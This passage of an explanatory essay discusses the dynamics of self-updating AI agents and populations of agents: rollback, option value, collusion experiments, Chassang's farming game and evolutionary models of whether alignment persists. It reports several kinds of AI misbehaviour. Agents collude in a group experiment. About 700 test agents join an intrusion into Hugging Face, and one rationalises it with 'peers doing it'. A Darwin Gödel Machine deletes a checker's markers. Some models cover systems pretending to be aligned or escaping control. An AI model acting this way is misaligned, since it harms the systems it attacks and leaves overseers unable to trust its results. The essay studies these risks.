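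A rollback restores the agent's state but not its environment. An agent rolled back from version 300 to version 40 will encounter files that version 300 wrote and users whose expectations version 300 shaped. If a poisoned web page or a misleading test led to the bad update, it will still be there, and the restored version may propose the same update again. Before restarting the agent, its overseers need to remove the cause or block that update.

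### The value of waiting and the cost of delay

It can make sense to delay a permanent change even if it looks beneficial. Suppose the payment company could speed up its agent by permanently deleting old records. The change has an 80% chance of gaining the company $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing it $300,000. A month of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, but would reduce the eventual gain or loss by a tenth.

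| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the records now | 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000 = $20,000 |
| Test for a month, then decide | 0.8 × $90,000 = $72,000 |
| Make the change now, with a way back that limits the loss to $30,000 | 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $74,000 |

Keeping the decision open gains the company $52,000, which economists call an option value. The gain comes from what the company learns while it waits. If it learned nothing from the test, waiting would cost it a tenth of the $20,000. If the company can undo the change cheaply, it does slightly better by going ahead at once.

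An agent can learn about a change from a small trial without committing to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that can adopt AI fully, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. A firm that waits learns how the technology develops, but it learns how the technology works in its own organisation only by running a pilot. For a self-updating agent, the equivalent would be to run the new version on a copy of the system, without access to irreversible actions. However, even a thorough trial may not reveal which later improvements a change rules out, as in the four-task example of Cai and colleagues.

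Delay has risks too, especially if it applies to every update. If changes to an agent's memory keep causing drift while repairs wait for approval, the chance of repair at each step falls. In the three-state model, halving that chance nearly halved the time to lock-in. Overseers would do better to delay permanent changes and let tested repairs through quickly.

The same trade-off arises for whole generations of AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that could irreversibly lose control of its AI. It separates "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger system, from "state hazard", the danger of keeping the current one in operation. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. In the model, pausing therefore helps only if the laboratory uses the time for productive safety research.

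Gan's scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

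If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and the delay within 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers then lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, seven and a half months of it at the start are enough to meet both limits, and the loss falls to 4.1%. These figures depend on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

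In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts more weight on the harm from delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since people now alive will die of age and illness if nothing changes. He finds that, for them, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He notes in the introduction that he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk. Counting future generations, who would lose everything in a permanent catastrophe, would strengthen the case for waiting.

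Waiting can also remove options. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. For example, nobody will sell fire insurance for a house that is already burning. Such agreements are an exception to the common view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know more about the world after advanced AI. Two companies that do not yet know whose agents will be more capable might both accept an independent gate today, but a year later the one in the lead may see no reason to agree.

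## Groups of self-updating agents

When several self-updating agents work side by side, the others can alter an agent's trajectory in three ways:

- Imitation: an agent sees a peer succeed with some behaviour and adopts it.
- Selection: some agents win more resources and get copied more often, so their traits spread.
- Strategic change: an agent edits its own goals because others can see them and will treat it differently.

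Selection can change a population even if no agent in it is updated. Suppose 50 careful agents and 50 reckless ones are never updated, but their owners keep copying the reckless ones because those earn more. Most agents will soon be reckless, and a gate that only checks updates would not detect the shift.

### Visible goals as commitments

Everitt and colleagues' theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals assumes that nobody reacts to a change of goals itself. If others do react, an agent can benefit from changing its goals, for example by making itself always honour contracts.

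In an invented example, a supplier's agent sells a service to a customer's agent, which has to pay in advance. Once paid, the supplier's agent can do the work and make a $2,000 profit, or keep the money without doing the work and make $3,000.

| Goal of the supplier's agent | What it does once paid | Profit if the customer can read the goal | Profit if the customer cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | keeps the money | $0, because the customer won't pay | $3,000 if the customer pays, otherwise $0 |
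| Profit, but never at the cost of a promise | does the work | $2,000 | $2,000 if the customer pays, otherwise $0 |

If a customer can read an agent's goal, an agent that cares only about profit would choose to become one that also keeps its promises. This is a stronger commitment than a promise, because the changed agent no longer wants to break its word. The agent has no reason to change if the customer can't read its goal.

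Economists have studied this effect in models where preferences evolve. They found that visible preferences can act as commitments, so evolution need not favour agents that maximise their own material payoff (Chassang, 2026, *Interactive Alignment*). The effect doesn't always favour kindness. An agent could make itself refuse any deal that gives it less than 80% of the gains, and a partner who saw this would do best to accept the other 20%. If both agents did this, they would never reach a deal.

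### An agent learning alone and in a group

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how experience changes the behaviour of single agents and of groups. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent's prompt included what had happened in earlier rounds.

A single agent solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. It lost 0.7 units when it used the tool and 0.2 when it reasoned alone, and it gained 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore gives a higher expected return only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

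The researchers tested four models on hard problems, first with no history and then after one to five easy problems. Two of the models were versions of Qwen3-4B that they had trained with two common methods, DPO and GRPO, to use the tool.

| Model | Tool use, before and after five easy problems | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
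| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The trained versions began with higher accuracy than the original Qwen3-4B and ended slightly below it. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, so the original model's fall of 4.5 points could be due to chance, but the trained versions' falls of 13 or 14 points are less likely to be. Han and colleagues describe the change as self-interested. It looks more like bad generalisation, since the agents applied a habit that increases reward on easy problems to hard ones, where it can reduce it. Reluctance to use a tool is also a mild form of misalignment.

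In the group experiment, eight agents based on Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude in each of three rounds. In a typical setting, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After every round, all the agents saw the others' choices and the outcome.

With these payoffs, colluding has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above one half. If the other seven agents each collude with the same probability, independently, one can calculate how high that probability has to be:

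| Colluders needed for success | Collusion pays if each other agent colludes with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, which is still about the level at which collusion becomes advantageous. Over the following rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were necessary, early failures discouraged collusion, which often fell almost to zero. In one run with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight as three agents that had been cautious in the first round joined in after seeing the others succeed.

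These first-round figures are consistent with a sample of only 56 decisions, and three rounds are a very short trajectory. Deleting the stored history would presumably undo the change, as in Tallam's experiment.

In a third experiment, the effects of training lasted better. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. Untrained Qwen3-4B agents increasingly made proposals against their own side, especially when they were in a small minority. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles rarely broke them in any round. This result is a counterexample to the paper's general conclusion that current training offers little protection.

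Imitation also played a part in a serious incident in 2026. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI capabilities test took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board they had set up. Chassang quotes from published accounts of their reasoning. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended task, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and declined to join. The board also worked as a shared memory, through which agents could influence others that started much later. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent found it and accepted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how the test was scored.

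### Closed societies of agents

Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) that a society of agents cannot stay as safe as it was at the start if it keeps improving itself in complete isolation from human input.

The argument has two steps. First, if the agents receive no outside input, their information about human safety standards can't increase from one round to the next. This follows from a standard theorem of information theory, but the theorem allows the information to stay the same forever.

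The second step is about rare behaviour. If the agents generate 1,000 samples in each round and train on them, a safe response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given round. Wang and colleagues assume that if neither a response nor anything similar appears, training makes that response rarer by a fixed proportion. Under this assumption, rare safe responses tend to disappear.

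This is a plausible way for safety to erode, but it does not prove that erosion is inevitable. The second step applies only after some safe behaviour has become very rare, and only to agents that train on their own samples in this way. An isolated society could also pass every output through a judge that no update can change, which would block certain unsafe outputs while everything else evolved.

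In their experiments, agents based on Qwen3-8B updated themselves for 20 rounds, some by training and others through a shared memory. Both kinds became easier to trick into harmful answers and less accurate on questions that invite common misconceptions. For the agents that trained, the average harmfulness of their answers to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiments had no comparison group with human feedback, so they can't show that isolation caused these changes.

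The paper also presents examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents joined it and wrote doctrine. But Moltbook is not a closed society. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), people can't post there directly but can act through AI assistants. A person may therefore be behind any given post, so the examples are weak evidence of what agents do on their own.

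### Selection among lines of successors

In biology, Fisher's theorem describes how selection raises average fitness, the average number of offspring. If offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. For example, if half a population has one offspring each and the other half has two, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation, two thirds of the population have two offspring each, so the mean is 1.67, an increase of 0.25/1.5.

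*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what happens when each AI designs its own successors, which may have little in common with it. Fitness here is the computing power that people allocate to an AI's descendants. Fitness need not rise, because every AI in a line might design a successor worse than itself.

The long-run success of a line depends on the geometric mean of its growth per generation. Suppose line X alternately triples and stays the same size, while line Y doubles every time. X leads 3 to 2 after one generation but trails 3 to 4 after two, and it falls further behind with each additional pair of generations. Selection can therefore favour an AI that designs good designers over one that performs better itself.

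Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. This is reassuring only if fitness measures the right thing. If deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. That removes one target for deception, but an agent can also cheat on an objective test. For example, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that a checker relied on.

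### The farming game

The AIs in Harris's model don't communicate or respond to one another. Chassang studies agents that do, and asks whether they could keep each other aligned without human control.

Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. In every period, barley farms meet hops farms at random, and a pair can make beer only if both agents agree to trade. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die, and the survivors win the vacant places in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits its rules, which Chassang calls its constitution, from the farm that won the place. Agents can read a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade.

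If s is the share of beer that a farm gives away, its fitness is

f = (1 − s) × (probability that it finds a willing partner)

In a very large population, the share of farms with a given constitution changes according to the replicator equation:

rate of change = current share × (f − average f) / average f

Types with above-average fitness grow and the others shrink. If everyone trades with everyone, farms that give away half their beer have a fitness of 0.5 and selfish farms have a fitness of 1, so the generous farms die out.

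Generous farms could protect themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. Suppose every farm shares half its beer and trades only with farms that share. A selfish newcomer finds no partners and dies out. But a newcomer that shares and would trade with anyone does as well as the others, because no farm checks whether its partners also refuse selfish farms. Such farms can become common by chance, and selfish newcomers can then find partners.

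A further rule could require partners to enforce the first one, but nobody would enforce this new rule. Nobody enforces the last rule in any finite chain, so farms can drop it without penalty. Then nobody enforces the rule before it, and so on down to sharing itself. Chassang proves that no population that gives beer to humans and has only a finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable. A population is stable in this sense if it returns to its original mix after a small invasion by any new type, as a population of selfish farms does.

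A recursive rule avoids the unravelling by requiring partners to have the same rule. A "norm enforcer" shares, and trades only with farms whose constitutions are at least as demanding as its own, including this requirement. Anyone who drops any part of the constitution loses all norm enforcers as partners. If a small fraction ε of the farms are such mutants, they can trade only with each other, so their fitness is at most ε. The norm enforcers' fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε), which is higher as long as

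ε < (1 − s) / (2 − s)

If they give away half their beer, they can drive out any group of mutants that makes up less than a third of the population.

This is harder to sustain than cooperation within human groups. When people punish those who don't cooperate, the whole group may benefit and outgrow its rivals. Here, humans get the beer, so a group of norm enforcers expands more slowly than a group of selfish farms.

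### Repeated mutation in a finite population

The replicator equation describes a single small invasion of an infinite population. In a finite population where mutations never stop, selfish mutants will occasionally exceed one third of the population by chance. Norm enforcers can also return to a selfish population by chance, but they have to reach two thirds before they have the advantage.

Chassang calculates how often each happens for N farms that are either selfish or norm enforcers. One farm is replaced at a time, and mutations are equally likely in both directions. The chance that a single selfish mutant's descendants take over a population of norm enforcers is

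1 / (2 − s)^(N−1)

and the chance that a single norm enforcer's descendants take over a selfish population is

((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N−1)

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the first is 1/1.5⁹, or about 2.6%, and the second is 1/3⁹, or about 0.005%. Takeovers by selfish farms are therefore 512 times as likely. As mutations become very rare, the population is almost always entirely one type or the other, and the long-run share of norm enforcers approaches

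(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

In the example, this is (1/512) / (1 + 1/512) = 1/513, or about 0.2%. The share depends strongly on how much the farms give away and on the size of the population:

| Share of beer given to humans | 10 farms | 100 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.7% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.2% | practically zero |

A population that can resist every small invasion may thus be rare in the long run. Economists call a state "stochastically stable" if the share of time a population spends in it stays above zero as mutations become ever rarer. Norm enforcers meet this definition for any fixed number of farms, but their share of the time shrinks to zero as the number of farms grows, so Chassang counts them as unstable.

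The formula gives shares of time but not how long a collapse takes. With 100 farms that give away half their beer, only about one selfish mutant in 3 × 10¹⁷ would take over on its own. If mutations were rare, norm enforcers who started in control would therefore stay in control for an extremely long time. A rapid collapse in a population of that size requires many mutations at once.

### Simulations with 100 farms

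Chassang also ran the game with language model agents. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds, and 40 farms died and were replaced in each round. Each farm's constitution was a list of up to ten principles in plain English. After each round, every farm had a 25% chance of having one of its ten slots rewritten from scratch, based only on the latest round. The model then revised the whole list, mainly to add useful facts such as which seeds grew best.

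All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. Altruists had to return at least half their beer to humans. Altruistic enforcers also refused partners who did not commit to returning at least 40%, and norm enforcers added a version of the recursive rule. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind:

| Initial constitution | Share of beer returned to humans | Beer returned to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
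|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. Over the last 20 rounds, farms in all three groups returned only about 6% on average. Norm enforcers returned a larger share than altruistic enforcers, but hardly more beer, because they refused so many trades that total production fell. Farms were still refusing many trades at the end, even though they had mostly stopped sharing and the refusals no longer protected the humans' share.

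Few farms became openly selfish. Their commitments to humans gradually became weaker or conditional, or gave way to notes about growth and seeds.

Rewriting, rather than selection, may have been the main cause of this decline. A given principle had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten in each round (a quarter of one in ten), so its chance of surviving 100 rounds was about 8%. If a farm returned half its beer until it lost the sharing principle and nothing afterwards, rewriting alone would reduce the average over 100 rounds to about 18%. The altruists' result of 13.9% is not far below that. Separating the two effects would require a control run in which vacant farms went to random winners. The enforcers' better results suggest that refusing to trade did remove some of the mutants.

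### Enforcers that adapt to their numbers

Norm enforcers are weakest when they are a minority, because they give away beer and refuse most of their potential partners. Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" norm enforcers, which share with each other and exclude outsiders only when enough farms are norm enforcers. In the mathematical version, they behave exactly like selfish farms while they are a minority. Once they form a large enough majority, they first stop trading with outsiders and then start to share.

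Enforcers that wait until their share of the population is at least 1/(2 − s), which is two thirds when s is 0.5, never expand more slowly than selfish farms. Chassang proves that, for any number of farms, if mutations are rare, the population then spends at least half its time in a state where every farm is a pragmatic enforcer and humans receive their full share.

The simulated version was less extreme. Farms returned at least 50% of their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They relaxed their trading rules when the average return to humans in the previous round was below 40%. They returned 33.0% of their beer overall, and humans received 4,334 units, about a quarter more than from norm enforcers. This difference is barely significant at the 5% level. The share returned still declined over time, but it always stayed above the other groups' shares. The four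 constitutions ranked in the same order with another language model, Qwen3-8B.

In the mathematical version, a pragmatic enforcer in a minority gives the humans nothing, so they can't tell it from a selfish farm by its behaviour. Pragmatism also gives an agent a legitimate reason to stop sharing whenever it believes that others have stopped, and that belief could be wrong or self-serving.

### Whether installed alignment persists

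In the farming game, humans only receive beer, but in Lo and Zhao's model they can also reward the AI systems that help them. Copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them. Helping humans works like insurance against such failures, because a copy that helps gives up a fraction c of its resources, but humans are more likely to restore it after a failure.

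If humans restore only helpful copies after a failure, and the AI cannot restore itself, a line of AI copies grows fastest when a fraction p/c of them help. Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and c is the fraction of growth a copy loses by helping. If p is 2% and c is 10%, selection favours a line in which 20% of copies help. With the same values, if the line could restore itself about a fifth as well as humans could, selection would favour no help.

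Lo and Zhao then suppose that people first use their control over AI to establish a high level of alignment, and later lose that control. Their Proposition 8 describes what follows if human rewards stay the same from then on:

- If the type that grows fastest under those rewards is present, the average level of alignment converges to that type's level, whatever the level was when control ended.
- If selection favours no alignment, the least aligned type present takes over.
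- If humans help all AI systems equally, every aligned type loses ground on average to a fully selfish one.

To illustrate the last case, suppose that alignment uses 5% of a system's resources, failures are rare, and 50 generations of AI pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to selfish systems falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its original value. If the two types start out equally common, aligned systems end up as about 7% of the population.

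The decline can be much slower if humans still favour aligned systems to some extent. In three simulated cases, selection would eventually reduce the average level of alignment to 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. After 50 AI generations, the average was still at least 0.87 in all three, and it typically took 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the case, to get close to its final level. A high level of alignment soon after control ends is therefore little evidence that the alignment will last.

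Human control can also favor misaligned AIs while it lasts. Suppose real alignment reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to be aligned by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Lo and Zhao find that truly aligned systems then grow fastest only if the penalty for apparent selfishness is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Below that range, openly selfish systems grow faster. Above it, pretenders do, because evaluators sometimes penalize aligned systems by mistake but, by assumption, never penalize pretenders. Lo and Zhao present such thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody knows the real values.

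### Visible constitutions, mutation and copying

The enforcers in the farming game can read their partners' constitutions. In practice, a developer may publish an agent's constitution, but Chassang points out that outsiders would struggle to check whether the agent applies it to every important decision. Enforcement can survive some deception. Suppose a selfish farm passes as a norm enforcer in a fraction q of its meetings. Among norm enforcers its fitness is q, compared with 1 − s for the enforcers, so it spreads only if q is greater than 1 − s. Farms that give away half their beer therefore need to recognise a selfish farm in at least half of its meetings, and farms that give away 90% need to recognise it in at least 90%. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge partners by their past choices, but an agent that behaves well only when observed would also pass that test.

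Chassang chose a high mutation rate for the simulations, along with a 40% death rate, to speed up evolution and save money. An agent whose owners protect its core rules from editing would lose them far more slowly. But there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it, so the equal mutation rates in the mathematical model probably favour the enforcers too much.

Generosity puts agents at a disadvantage here because they are assumed to be copied in proportion to their resources. At present, people decide which AI systems to run and copy, and they may prefer the ones that serve them well. If humans returned more than one unit of resources for every unit of beer they received, the farms would gain resources by sharing and would need no enforcement. In the Hugging Face incident, ideas and techniques spread, but the agents apparently made no full copies of themselves. Ideas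 and techniques can spread because they are persuasive or visibly successful, even if the agents that hold them control few resources.

Enforcement also depends on agents needing one another. If one farm could grow both barley and hops, it could make beer alone, and no other farm's refusal to trade would affect it.
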